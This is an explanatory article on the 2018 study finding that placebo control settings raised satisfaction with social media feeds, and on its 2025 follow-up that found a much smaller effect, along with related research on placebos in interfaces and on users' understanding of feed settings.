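# "The Illusion of Control": the 2018 study of placebo settings in social media feeds

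## Why would anyone test a setting that does not work?

*The Illusion of Control*, by Kristen Vaccaro and five co-authors (2018), reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. The setting that did not work changed the feed at random instead of as its label described. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), whose team included Vaccaro and two of her original co-authors, found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*.

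A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media service shows a user. Ranking is the automated choice of which posts a feed shows and in what order. A control setting is a slider, switch or button meant to let the user change how a system behaves, and social media companies offer many of them for their feeds. If people like a feed better merely because it has a slider, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the slider does anything.

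### Why a feed setting is hard to check

Facebook's News Feed, for example, ranks everything that a user's friends and followed pages have posted. Its software picks posts according to the user's connections and past activity, and by the mid-2010s it weighed close to 100,000 factors. The user sees only the resulting feed.

It is easy to tell that a volume knob works because the sound changes at once, while the listener still remembers how loud it was, and nothing else is changing the volume. A setting such as "see fewer posts like this" has none of these advantages. Someone who saw four cooking videos yesterday and two today cannot tell whether the setting removed two or whether fewer people posted cooking videos. The words "like this" could refer to the topic, the author or the format. The change might also arrive late or wear off.

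Hsu and colleagues describe the impact of many social media settings as "vague, delayed, or unverifiable", and note that platforms seldom document exactly what a setting does or give users an easy way to confirm that it worked. Some settings are easier to test than others. In June 2018 Facebook (2018) listed See First, Hide, Unfollow and Snooze among its feed controls. A user who unfollows someone and then sees a new post from that person in the feed knows that something went wrong. A setting that promises fewer posts is harder to check than one that promises none, because the user would have to count posts without knowing how many to expect. Northeastern University (2026) reported that the effect of TikTok's "Not interested" button can be short-lived, which a user would struggle to establish alone.

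Many users have not known that there was any ranking to adjust. Five of the 2018 study's six authors had worked on an earlier project about this, *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015). The researchers recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and asked them whether a public post shared by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook curated the feed. They expected Sarah's post to be there, and when they missed a friend's post they blamed their fast scrolling or infrequent visits. All 15 participants who did know about the ranking had already used at least one Facebook setting to adjust their feed.

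The researchers then showed each participant FeedVis, an application they had built for the study. It displayed, in two columns, everything the person's friends had posted over a period of up to a week and the posts that had reached the feed. Many of those who had not known about the filtering were astonished, and some participants were angry. Seven had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared did not post. The paper's title comes from a participant who had taken a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that the two were not close. So people had explanations for what they saw in the feed, but they were wrong. Participants' anger often faded as they looked through the hidden posts, and by the end 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filtering.

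Two to six months later, the team emailed all the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had started trying to steer what they saw, for instance by sorting the feed by "Most Recent" or thinking harder about which posts to "like".

Eslami and colleagues conclude in their abstract that knowing about the ranking strengthened people's overall feelings of control, but the evidence for this is thin. The email had questions about satisfaction and changes in use, with room for comments, but none about feeling in control. The study also had no comparison group, and one respondent wrote of feeling "less empowered" because the rules could change at any time. The replies do support the narrower claim that people who learn about ranking often look for ways to influence it.

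According to *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025), earlier studies found that users' sense of agency stayed low despite those efforts because they could not tell whether their strategies had any effect.

### Better results, or just having a control?

Some evidence already suggested that people like having controls. Harper, Xu and Kaur (2015) studied a recommender system, which is software that suggests items based on a user's preferences. They let users adjust how much an item's popularity and recency counted. Users with these controls rated the resulting recommendations much more positively, and different users settled on different settings.

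That last finding suggests that better results explain at least part of the higher ratings. If people want different mixes, a control that gives each of them the right mix should please them. But because the controls in this experiment worked, everyone who had one also got recommendations closer to their own taste. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of having a control from the effect of getting better recommendations.

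The main reason to test a setting that does not work is to separate the effect of believing in a control from the effect of the control working. Suppose three groups of people rate a feed. The first group has no control, the second has a working control, and the third has a control that looks identical to the second group's but does not do what it promises. The difference in ratings between the first and third groups estimates what people gain from having a control they believe in. The difference between the third and second groups estimates what they gain from the control doing its job.

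But the arithmetic holds only if the false control leaves the feed about as good as it was before. A control that shuffles posts might not, because it could bring up something more interesting than the user would otherwise have seen, or push down something they wanted.

### Placebos in medicine and in interfaces

In medicine, a placebo is a sham or inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, that nonetheless helps patients. Drug trials give some patients a placebo to test whether the drug does better, and the third group gets a false control for the same reason. A large part of the placebo effect comes from what patients expect, but learned association can also contribute. Hsu and colleagues cite clinical research in which doctors paired a drug that suppresses the immune system with an inert drink. The drink came to produce some of the drug's effect, even when patients knew it was inert.

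Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, borrowed the word "placebo" for an interface, or a description of a system, that implies a function the system does not perform. The system may do nothing or behave randomly. A placebo control is a setting of this kind, and in both the 2018 and the 2025 studies it changed the feed at random. These researchers mostly look for an expectation effect, a change in how people judge or use a system that comes from what they believe it does.

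Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns, two computer scientists at the University of York, provided an early example in 2015. They had a few dozen people play *Don't Starve*, a survival game, and falsely told them that it included an adaptive AI, software that adjusts the game to the person playing it. Players felt more immersed when they had been told about the AI, according to Guarino in *Study Finds Gamers Can’t Tell ‘Adaptive AI’ From the Placebo Effect*.

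This design is appealing because the deception consisted entirely of words. The game did not change, so the false description is the obvious explanation for the difference. Results are harder to interpret when people can operate the false control. Hsu and colleagues point to a later experiment in which Denisova and another co-author gave players power-ups, objects that are supposed to make a player stronger but in this case did nothing. Players again reported more immersion, perhaps because they expected to be stronger, or perhaps because they just enjoyed collecting flashy objects. A random feed control raises the same difficulty, since the user moves it and different posts really do appear.

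The comparison with medicine is weakest when it comes to explaining the result. A sugar pill has no plausible biological way to cure a patient, so doctors can attribute a patient's improvement to psychology. With an interface, every candidate explanation is psychological, so calling the result a "placebo effect" does not identify which one is correct.

Results like these also matter to anyone who runs user studies. If people rate a system more highly because someone told them it was clever, the ratings partly measure their expectations. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024), a paper on false beliefs about display refresh rates, cites several such experiments, including the 2018 feed study, as a reason for researchers to control for participants' expectations.

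### Langer's "illusion of control"

Placebo controls also exist outside the laboratory. Some pedestrian-crossing buttons and some "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing. The Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer said in CNN's article on such buttons, *Illusion of control*, that they do have a psychological effect. The 2018 study takes its title from her work.

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, used the phrase to mean an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would be overconfident in games of chance that included features of games of skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In her best-known test, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one. Those who had chosen were more reluctant to sell or exchange their ticket, which Langer read as a sign that they felt more likely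 to win. The paper became a foundation for research on problem gambling, although Clark and Wohl (2021) write that the psychological mechanisms behind the illusion "remain elusive".

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) challenged the part of the theory that concerns choice. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in total, and write that they initially expected the effect to be robust. They also point out that reluctance to part with a ticket does not show that its owner feels luckier. Langer's tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the one they picked, or dreaded the regret of giving it up and then watching it win.

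In the first experiment, participants either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and then rated their chances of winning. The average rating on a nine-point scale was 5.49 for those who picked and 5.45 for those who did not. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. The measures could detect a difference when there was one. When some numbers really had better odds than others, people who could choose bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who could not.

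The researchers did find a gap when they asked for numerical probabilities. With three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. Such a gap can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's estimate, though it looks like Langer's illusion. Suppose one person in five believes from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else thinks the three are equally likely. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and people's average estimate for their own box is 36.7%. If the boxes are handed out at random, the average is 33.3%.

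To see which account was right, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the box each participant considered most likely to win, whether or not that person had ended up with it. If choosing created the illusion, choosers should have rated their favourite box higher than non-choosers rated theirs. In the first four experiments that allowed this comparison, choosers did not give higher ratings. The researchers then ran two more experiments, with a preregistered analysis plan, in which some participants gave their estimates before they had chosen or received a box. They attribute the gap to beliefs that some participants already held about the boxes, and conclude that choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get what they want unless it does improve their chances. They tested only choice, so their results don't address Langer's other three factors.

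This does not refute the 2018 feed study, despite the shared title, because Langer's claim is that people overestimate their chance of success. The 2018 study measured feed satisfaction, which is how far participants said they enjoyed or were satisfied with the feed. A person can enjoy a feed more with a slider beside it without overestimating their chance of success at anything. For the same reason, Langer's lottery results never directly supported the finding about feeds.

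One of the 17 experiments comes close to the question about feeds because it also measured satisfaction. The researchers showed each participant four identical-looking chocolates and said the flavours might differ, though all were the same plain dark chocolate. Some participants chose one and others received one at random. After eating it, choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and non-choosers at 7.00, a difference well within chance. This is some reason to doubt that an empty choice makes people happier with what they get. But participants chose only once and the chocolate did not change afterwards, whereas someone who moves a slider on a feed sees new posts appear and can keep trying until they like the result.

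## What did the 2018 study do, and what did it find?

Vaccaro was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois when the study appeared in Montreal in April 2018 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Her co-authors included her adviser, Karrie Karahalios, and Dylan Huang, whom Vaccaro's CV lists among the undergraduates she mentored.

The team built an experimental feed viewer and used it in two paired studies, one based on interviews and one online. They also looked at how people steered their feeds on the services they already used.

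The abstract of *The illusion of control* reports the findings in words, with no sample sizes, test statistics or margins of error. It also doesn't separate the interview results from those of the online study. Hsu and colleagues, who rebuilt parts of the experiment for the 2025 study, describe the design in more detail and give the size of the main effect, but not the number of participants.

### Ten posts and a slider

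The participants were a convenience sample of Twitter users, chosen because they were easy to recruit rather than drawn at random from all users. They looked at a Twitter feed that showed ten posts at a time. According to Hsu and colleagues, a participant who never touched a control saw only those ten tweets throughout the study.

The control was a slider labeled only "Popularity", with no explanation of what it did. It had no on-off switch, so it was always filtering the feed.

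Participants had to decide for themselves what "popularity" meant. It could mean how many likes a post had, how often people had shared it, or how many followers its author had. A celebrity's post with few likes would seem popular if they went by followers, but not if they went by likes.

The researchers call such controls "difficult-to-validate" in their abstract. The popularity slider was still easier to check than many real settings, because new posts appeared as soon as someone moved it. If the viewer also displayed the number of likes on each post, as the 2025 version did, a determined participant could have compared the posts at the two ends of the slider. But ten posts are a small sample, and the participant would have needed some idea of how many likes to expect.

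### What the random version changed

Participants could move a slider to get different posts. The working version selected posts by popularity, and the placebo version randomized the feed.

The 2025 study, for example, paired a working slider with a placebo. For the working slider, Hsu and colleagues sorted the threads in a feed (a thread is a post and its chain of replies) by the number of likes on the first post, then divided them into seven bands, one for each slider position. For the placebo, they shuffled all the threads and divided them into seven equal groups, again one for each position.

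With a random slider like this, each thread has a one-in-seven chance of belonging to the band the slider is supposed to show. Someone who asks for the most popular posts will get a few of them by luck, mixed in with everything else. The 2018 slider may have shuffled posts differently, but in its random version, too, the user's choice didn't affect how popular the displayed posts were.

The settings in the 2018 study did influence the feed, but in ways unrelated to their labels. Later summaries often omit this detail. For example, *The Illusion of Performance* says the settings raised satisfaction even when they had "no actual influence".

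If the slider had really done nothing, participants would have moved it and seen the same ten posts, and many would probably have decided it was broken. The study provides no evidence that people are happier with a control that does nothing. It also can't rule out that participants liked the random slider partly because it let them see more than ten posts, one of the rival explanations the 2025 team raised.

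### How much did satisfaction rise?

The 2018 study used a within-subjects design, in which each participant experienced several conditions and rated the feed in each. Some people rate everything higher than others do, and comparing each person's ratings only with their own removes that source of noise. The drawback is that one condition can affect how people rate the next. For example, a plain feed might seem worse to someone who has just had a slider.

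Hsu and colleagues put the gain from the placebo control at about 1 point on a 7-point scale, compared with having no control.

That gain is a sixth of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings, which is large for such a small change to a screen. Choosing a chocolate produced no gain close to that size in the experiment by Klusowski and colleagues.

The average doesn't show how the gain was distributed. Nearly everyone may have rated the feed one point higher, or a third of the participants may have rated it three points higher while the rest saw no difference. We also can't tell how precise the estimate is without the sample size and the spread of the ratings. A one-point gain among 20 people would be much weaker evidence than the same gain among 500.

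The published summaries also contain no figures showing whether the working control raised satisfaction more than the random one. According to the abstract, both raised it. The study therefore supports the claim that a control can please people even when it doesn't work as described, but not the claim that a random control pleases them as much as a working one.

The reported average also doesn't show whether participants had to use the controls to be more satisfied. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, summarized the result as greater satisfaction when controls were "present and visible", but a participant can see a slider without using it. The gain may have come only from those who moved the slider, or its presence may have been enough to make the others happier too.

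### "I must have done something wrong"

The researchers also studied what they call sensemaking, or how participants explained to themselves what the slider was doing. When the posts did not match their expectations, participants often took responsibility for the mismatch, with both the working control and the random one.

Participants who blamed themselves for a mismatch had noticed posts that did not fit, but they still did not conclude that the slider was at fault. So a failure to notice anything odd does not explain their satisfaction with the random slider.

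Hsu and colleagues write that participants in the 2018 study also easily found ways to explain how unexpected posts still fulfilled the setting's purpose. This differs a little from self-blame, because the person decides that nothing went wrong.

Neither the abstract nor the 2025 paper quotes the participants' explanations, but an invented example shows how both reactions could work. Suppose someone moves the slider towards popular posts and sees a local bakery's tweet, which has three likes. They might keep believing in the slider by deciding that they had misunderstood which way it went, or that the tweet belongs there because the bakery is popular in their town.

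Hsu and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias might be involved. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence of what one already expects, and to notice and remember it more readily than evidence against it. Users can find plenty of such evidence with a random slider, since some posts will fit the label by chance.

People also blamed themselves when the control worked. A working slider still produces surprises whenever its designer defines popularity differently from the user, and to the participant it then looks much like a random one. The Facebook users whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed in 2015 had similarly blamed their own scrolling for missing posts that the ranking had left out.

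This suggests that complaints are a poor way for a company to find broken settings in its feed. If a software error made a popularity slider random, many users might assume they were using it badly and say nothing. They might do the same if the slider worked but had a confusing label. The company would have to test the setting directly by checking whether the posts it selects match its description.

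### What people did with their own feeds

The results were less favorable outside the experiment, where the researchers found that using social media's existing controls had little effect on people's satisfaction with their feeds. Users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly to reach the posts they wanted.

Scrolling quickly is crude, but its effect is immediate and obvious. The user doesn't have to find a menu, interpret a label or trust that the ranking will change. Hsu and colleagues also mention that some participants said they used certain platforms to keep up with close friends and others for news. Choosing which app to open is another way for people to control what they see without changing a setting.

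The random control that raised satisfaction was one the researchers had made for the experiment, while existing controls made little difference. A UC San Diego faculty profile, *Kristen M. Vaccaro*, blurs this difference between the experiment and everyday use. According to the profile, she found that "some existing ways of providing control" can function as placebos and increase satisfaction even when they don't work.

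The evidence about everyday use also has a weakness, because people choose whether to use a setting. Those who are unhappy with their feed may be the most likely to look for one. If a setting helps them, they might end up about as satisfied as everyone else, and the setting would appear to have had no effect. The researchers don't explain in the abstract how they measured the impact of existing controls or whether they allowed for this.

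### Why would a slider help in the experiment but not in real life?

The two results seem to conflict. Controls made people more satisfied with the experimental feed, yet real controls made little difference. The abstract doesn't explain why, but there are several plausible explanations.

The two results rest on different comparisons. The experiment tested the effect of having a setting by asking people to rate a feed with a slider and a feed without one. The everyday result compares people who use a real platform's settings with people who don't, but both groups have the settings available. If the mere presence of settings makes people happier, it does so for both groups, and comparing them will not reveal it.

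The experimental slider was also much easier to notice than real settings, which are often buried in menus. It sat on the same screen as the feed, and new posts appeared when people moved it. For their 2020 paper, Hsu and colleagues asked 36 people to find a sample of Facebook's feed settings, and all of them struggled with at least one.

Real settings can also stop working without the user realizing. In an example the same 2020 paper takes from research by Eslami and colleagues, some participants had told Facebook to sort their feed chronologically and did not know that it automatically went back to "Top Stories" after a while. A setting like that could please someone on the day they choose it and have no effect on how they feel about their feed a month later.

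Being satisfied with a feed is different from finding a particular thing in it. In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) reports that control settings improved satisfaction whether or not they worked, and "despite that" users described improvising to see what they wanted. A person might enjoy playing with a popularity slider and still have to scroll through the feed to find a post from their sister.

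These explanations are compatible, and the 2018 study wasn't designed to distinguish between them. A direct test would put the same slider in some people's own feeds for several weeks and compare those people with others who didn't get it.

### What the researchers concluded for design

In her dissertation abstract, Vaccaro writes that existing mechanisms for control "appear to fall short of users' needs", and she calls for renewed attention to control as a design feature. A cynical designer could instead read the 2018 study as permission to add a fake slider without building a working one.

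Vaccaro based that judgement partly on the slider, which showed that a control setting could raise satisfaction without working. She also studied appeals, which let users challenge a platform's decision about content, such as the removal of a post. Users had asked for humans to review automated decisions, but appeals did not make them see the system as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable. She then explored ways for users to shape how platforms make decisions in the first place.

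In a 2020 paper, Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, use the slider result more optimistically. They cite it as evidence that "well-designed feed settings" increase user satisfaction, and argue for making settings easier to find and understand. The recommendation is sensible, but the slider result supports it poorly, because a slider that shuffles posts is not well designed and still raised satisfaction. The result gives a company a reason to put a visible control next to the feed, whether or not it works. A better reason to make it work is that people come to a feed wanting particular things, and the 2018 participants were already improvising to get them.

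## Has the finding held up?

For several years, other researchers cited the 2018 result as settled, often alongside experiments in which people wrongly believed an AI was helping them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two such experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* and cited the 2018 study as one of the precursors to their work. They wrote that its control settings "do not influence anything", although the placebo slider did change the feed, at random.

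Their participants unscrambled letters to form English words. Some believed that software was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, but it never did. The final analysis of the first experiment included 255 people in three groups. One group believed that the puzzles got easier or harder depending on their mistakes, and another believed that an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam. The third group knew it had no help. People in the mistakes group expected to do better than the unaided group, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story made no clear difference. All three groups solved about the same share of the puzzles, between 68% and 71%.

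In the second experiment, 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without. They solved 61%, or about 24, in both cases, but afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the AI. Since the puzzles did not depend on what people believed, the false description probably caused the higher ratings. This makes it plausible that beliefs about a slider could affect someone's opinion of a feed. But Kosch and colleagues found an effect on people's ratings of their own performance, which is different from enjoyment.

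At least one paper published since the April 2025 follow-up cites the original feed study but not the follow-up. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) uses the 2018 result to support a prediction about chatbots. Participants chose between two chatbots that ran on the same model, one with a high performance rating and one with a lower rating but better energy efficiency. Those who picked the efficient one were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.3 out of 7 compared with 6. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but because participants chose their own chatbot, the two groups may also have differed in how easily they were pleased.

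### Five versions of a feed

Hsu and colleagues ran their main experiment in the spring of 2023 with a probability sample from a panel that the research organization NORC recruits from randomly selected US addresses. The sample was broader than the group of Twitter users in the 2018 study. After they removed careless responses and people who had seen an earlier version of the slider, 762 adults remained.

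Each participant spent 60 seconds on a computer browsing a Twitter feed that loaded more posts as they scrolled. Few people agreed to use their own Twitter account, so the main analysis covers only those who picked topics, such as sports or technology, and saw posts from accounts on those topics. The software should have collected fresh posts every day, but its server crashed six days into the study and nobody noticed until the end. About 90% of participants therefore saw posts from the same aging pool. Random assignment should have spread this problem evenly across the conditions, though stale posts may have made every version of the feed less enjoyable.

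| Version of the feed | Participants | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, newest posts first | 66 | – |
| No setting, random order | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 43 (29%) |

The team also changed the slider. In 2018 it was always filtering, so a feed with a slider differed from a feed without one even if nobody touched it. The new version had a switch that started off. Until a participant turned it on or moved the slider, the newest posts came first, as in the feed without a setting.

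After browsing, participants rated how much they agreed with two statements about satisfaction, such as "I enjoyed browsing the feed", and two about control, such as "I felt in control". The researchers added the two ratings in each pair to get a score from 0 to 8.

### Four possible reasons to like a slider

Hsu and colleagues wanted to know whether a random slider pleased people and why it might. They considered four mechanisms and chose the conditions so that each mechanism would produce a different pattern of results.

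The first is expectations. Someone who thinks popular posts are better may expect a popularity slider to improve the feed, then notice the good posts more than the bad ones. If so, people who use the slider should feel more in control, and therefore more satisfied, whether or not it works.

Another possibility is that clicking itself feels good. People may have learned to associate on-screen buttons with pleasant results, much as Pavlov's dogs associated a signal with food. The study included the swap button to test this idea, since it gave people something to click but hardly changed the feed. If the idea is right, the button's users should be more satisfied without feeling more in control.

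The researchers use "sovereignty" for the idea that people value being able to take control even if they never do. They saw hints of this in their 2020 work on Facebook, where people declined to change most of the settings they were shown but still liked learning about them. If this explanation is right, people who have a slider but never use it should be more satisfied than people with no slider.

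The last mechanism is randomness. A shuffled feed may show more varied or surprising posts than one sorted newest first. If people like that, they should prefer the random feed even without a control setting. The placebo slider would then be improving the feed, though not in the way its label described.

### A much smaller difference

Average satisfaction was similar in all five conditions. The largest gap was between the working slider and the random feed with no setting. Converted to a 7-point scale, the slider's advantage was 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that the true gain was below 0.45.

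Hsu and colleagues compare the 0.13 with the 2018 gain of about 1 point, a figure Vaccaro gave them in a personal communication. The 2018 figure is the difference between a placebo slider and no setting, whereas 0.13 is the difference between a working slider and a shuffled feed, so it doesn't measure the placebo effect. But because 0.13 is the largest average gap between any two conditions, the estimated gain from the placebo slider over the ordinary feed can't be larger.

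The researchers then looked separately at people who had used a setting and people who hadn't. Those who used either slider tended to feel a little more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and its effect on satisfaction was similarly small. The researchers estimated a probability of at least 85% that slider users were slightly more satisfied, which suggests a gain but doesn't rule out there being none.

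The other three mechanisms did worse. People who clicked the swap button were no more satisfied, and neither were people who had a slider but ignored it. The shuffled feed was no more popular than the ordinary one.

### Twitter users with their own feeds

A broad sample, a different experimental design or the new switch might have weakened the effect, so in July 2023 the team ran two follow-up experiments that were closer to the original. They recruited people who used Twitter at least once a month and showed them their own feeds. In one, each person tried three versions of the feed, as in the within-subjects design of 2018. The other included a slider more like the original one, with no explanation and no switch.

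Adding the people from the main experiment who had used their own accounts brought the total to 123 participants. They were much more interested in the controls. Among those with the working slider, 64% used it, compared with 60% of those with the placebo and 67% of those with the unexplained version.

Average satisfaction still barely changed. The working slider did no better than having no setting, and the largest plausible gain was 0.43 points on a 7-point scale. The order in which people saw the versions also mattered little, so the within-subjects design probably does not explain the large effect in 2018.

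The follow-ups were less clear about sovereignty. People with a slider reported feeling more in control even if they hadn't used it, but this did not make them more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people understood "I felt in control" in different ways. Those who ignored the slider may have meant that they could change the feed if they wanted to, while those who used it may have meant that they had succeeded in changing it. Responses to the two statements about control were only weakly correlated in the main experiment, which also suggests that the statements did not measure a single feeling.

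### How much could low use hide?

If a slider pleases only the people who use it, the average gain depends heavily on how many do, because it equals the share of people who use the slider multiplied by the average gain per user.

In the main experiment, 28% of people with the placebo slider used it. For the group's average to rise by 1 point, those users would have had to gain about 3.6 points each (1 divided by 0.28), more than half the distance from the bottom of a 7-point scale to the top. At 60% use, as in the follow-ups, the required gain falls to about 1.7 points, which is still large but less far-fetched.

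By the same arithmetic, the small average effect in the main experiment is compatible with a sizable benefit for a minority of users. Suppose the working slider had raised satisfaction by a full point for everyone who used it. With 32% using it, the average would have risen by only 0.32 points, which is within the range the researchers considered plausible.

In the follow-ups, 64% of people used the working slider, so a 1-point gain for each of them would have raised the average by 0.64, well above the upper end of 0.43. Low use may therefore explain part of the difference between 2018 and the main experiment, but it doesn't explain why the effect stayed small among Twitter users.

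Some caution is needed because Hsu and colleagues assumed that very large effects were improbable. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a starting assumption about which effects are likely. Before seeing any data, they gave less than a 1% chance that using a setting would triple the likelihood of the highest satisfaction score. An assumption like this pulls estimates towards zero, and the pull is stronger with fewer participants, so it probably matters more for the 123 people in the follow-ups than for the 762 in the main experiment.

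### Do expectations explain what is left?

Hsu and colleagues favor expectations as the explanation because the pattern they predicted appeared in both sets of data. Slider users felt more in control, feeling in control went with being satisfied, and the slider didn't have to work. In their discussion they write that expectations explain the effect, but in their conclusion they call them only "a promising explanation". Hsu, the lead author, is firmer in a doctoral dissertation, *Building better settings for online content curation* (2024), writing that the research demonstrated that expectations increased satisfaction.

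The more cautious wording is right because the researchers randomly assigned people to a feed with or without a slider, but participants decided whether to use it. Someone in a good mood, or someone who takes surveys seriously, might be more likely both to try the slider and to rate the feed highly. The slider would then seem to have increased their satisfaction, even if they would have been just as satisfied without it.

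The analysis did adjust for some differences of this kind: how familiar people were with social media, how good their feed probably seemed beforehand, and how much control they generally believed they had over events in their lives. It could not adjust for things the researchers hadn't measured, such as mood. Because participants rated their satisfaction and their feelings of control in the same questionnaire, a generally cheerful person could have scored high on both without one feeling causing the other.

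The researchers deliberately did not measure expectations, because earlier marketing research had found that asking people about their expectations can strengthen the effects. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the evidence for expectations indirect. The researchers inferred their role from who was satisfied and from the failure of the other three mechanisms to explain the result.

The same pattern could have other explanations. Someone with the placebo slider might try three positions and stop when a funny video appears. They would feel in control because they kept going until they found something good, and would enjoy the feed more as a result, even if they had expected nothing from the slider. The random feed without a setting doesn't test this, since its users couldn't reshuffle it and the swap button brought up no new posts. "The Illusion of Control" also leaves open the possibility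 that both mechanisms matter, with clicking being satisfying only when people expect the setting to be useful.

Research on other devices shows that raising expectations does not always change how people judge their experience. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In two of the three rounds, the students believed an AI was helping to guide the cursor. Before those rounds, they rated their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse. Yet their speed, accuracy and later ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Clicking on targets may also give people clearer feedback than browsing a feed, which would leave less room for expectations to shape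 their judgement.

A more direct test would give everyone the same random slider and vary only the description. Half the participants would be told that it selected posts by popularity, and the other half that it shuffled them. Both groups could use it to look for better posts, so any difference in satisfaction would have to come from what they believed about it. Hsu and colleagues suggest a related experiment that would change people's opinion of popular posts before they see the slider. They also propose measuring expectations in only some groups, to find out how much the measurement affects the results.

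### Ten posts at a time

The follow-ups copied several features of the 2018 study, but not the length of the feed. In 2018, moving the slider was the only way to see more than ten posts, and even the random version brought up new ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that getting new posts may have been a real benefit. In their own experiment, people could keep scrolling, so they didn't need the slider to find something more interesting.

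This explanation would account for the large gain from both sliders in 2018, since each gave access to more posts. If it is correct, much of that gain did not depend on people believing a false label, and an honest button marked "Show ten different posts" might have worked just as well.

Nobody has tested whether the ten-post limit explains the different results. An experiment could give some people a ten-post feed and others an endless one, each with and without the random slider. If the slider helped only when the feed was short, the limit would be the likely reason. The 2018 estimate could also have been too high by chance, or people's attitudes to Twitter and its settings might have changed in the five years between the experiments.

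The ten-post problem also led Hsu and colleagues to criticize the word "placebo", because it hides the difference between a benefit from belief and one from what the slider does. They recommend naming the suspected cause instead, as in "expectations effect" or "sovereignty effect".

The results come from one minute of browsing, in which most people were probably just passing the time. If they browsed for longer, they might get bored and find even a random slider useful for bringing up something new. Someone who wanted to know which posts were popular could be satisfied with the placebo slider but misinformed by it. Both studies also used a slider that changed the feed immediately, unlike many real settings, and neither shows how people feel about a slower one after weeks of use.

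## What would an honest control look like?

A company can't find out whether its popularity slider works by asking people how much they like their feed, even given the smaller placebo effect found in 2025. Ratings would reveal a broken slider only if people liked their feed clearly less with it than with a working one, and they didn't in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues.

Asking people whether they feel in control is no better. In the main 2025 experiment, using the random slider multiplied the estimated odds of a high score for feeling in control by about 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the working slider. The plausible ranges overlap heavily, so this doesn't mean that the random slider made people feel more in control than the working one did, but nobody could have used these answers to tell which slider worked.

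Ratings can also be too harsh. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility of a "nocebo effect", in which distrust makes a setting seem worse than it is. Some people believe they would still see personalized ads after turning them off, which may be a symptom of this effect. A company with a poor reputation could therefore get bad ratings for a control that works.

People may not prefer the design that gives them the strongest feeling of control. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) had 20 people try four versions of TikTok. Participants' average score on an agency questionnaire rose from 4.56 to 5.25 when they had to start each video themselves. Yet they preferred a version that stopped after a fixed number of videos until they chose to load more, which raised the score only to 4.75, an increase that could be due to chance. One participant said they opened the app to be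 carried along. A company can use ratings like these to learn what people enjoy, but someone has to examine the feed to learn whether a setting works.

### People use settings they misunderstand

In a 2020 study, Hsu and colleagues asked 75 people online whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed. Twenty-four of the settings were real. About half the participants did no better than chance. Those who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

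The researchers also walked 35 people through the settings in their own accounts, and 33 of them (94%) changed at least one. An interviewer asked about each setting in turn, so people would probably change fewer on their own. Still, the result suggests that people leave settings alone partly because they don't know about them.

Many participants misunderstood what they were changing. Eight of the 35 thought that turning off ad personalization, or removing interests or advertisers from their ad preferences, would reduce the number of ads. Eight thought that turning off personalization would stop Facebook from sharing their personal information with advertisers, although Facebook says advertisers can't access it. In another task, the researchers asked people to find the setting that permanently deletes an account. Ten chose the one that deactivates it temporarily, and eight of them thought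 they had found the right one.

These settings may have worked as Facebook intended. Even a control that works as intended can mislead people who understand its label differently from its designer. Better wording and layout might help. None of the four participants who saw deletion and deactivation side by side confused them, though four people are too few to be conclusive. Hsu and colleagues suggest settings with effects that people can verify, and short explanations. Facebook's explanation of one ad setting was more than 150 words long.

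### Do the buttons on real feeds work?

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest test of YouTube's feedback buttons. *Does this button work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to recommended videos. Each volunteer was randomly assigned one of YouTube's own forms of feedback, which the extension sent when they clicked the button. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterward.

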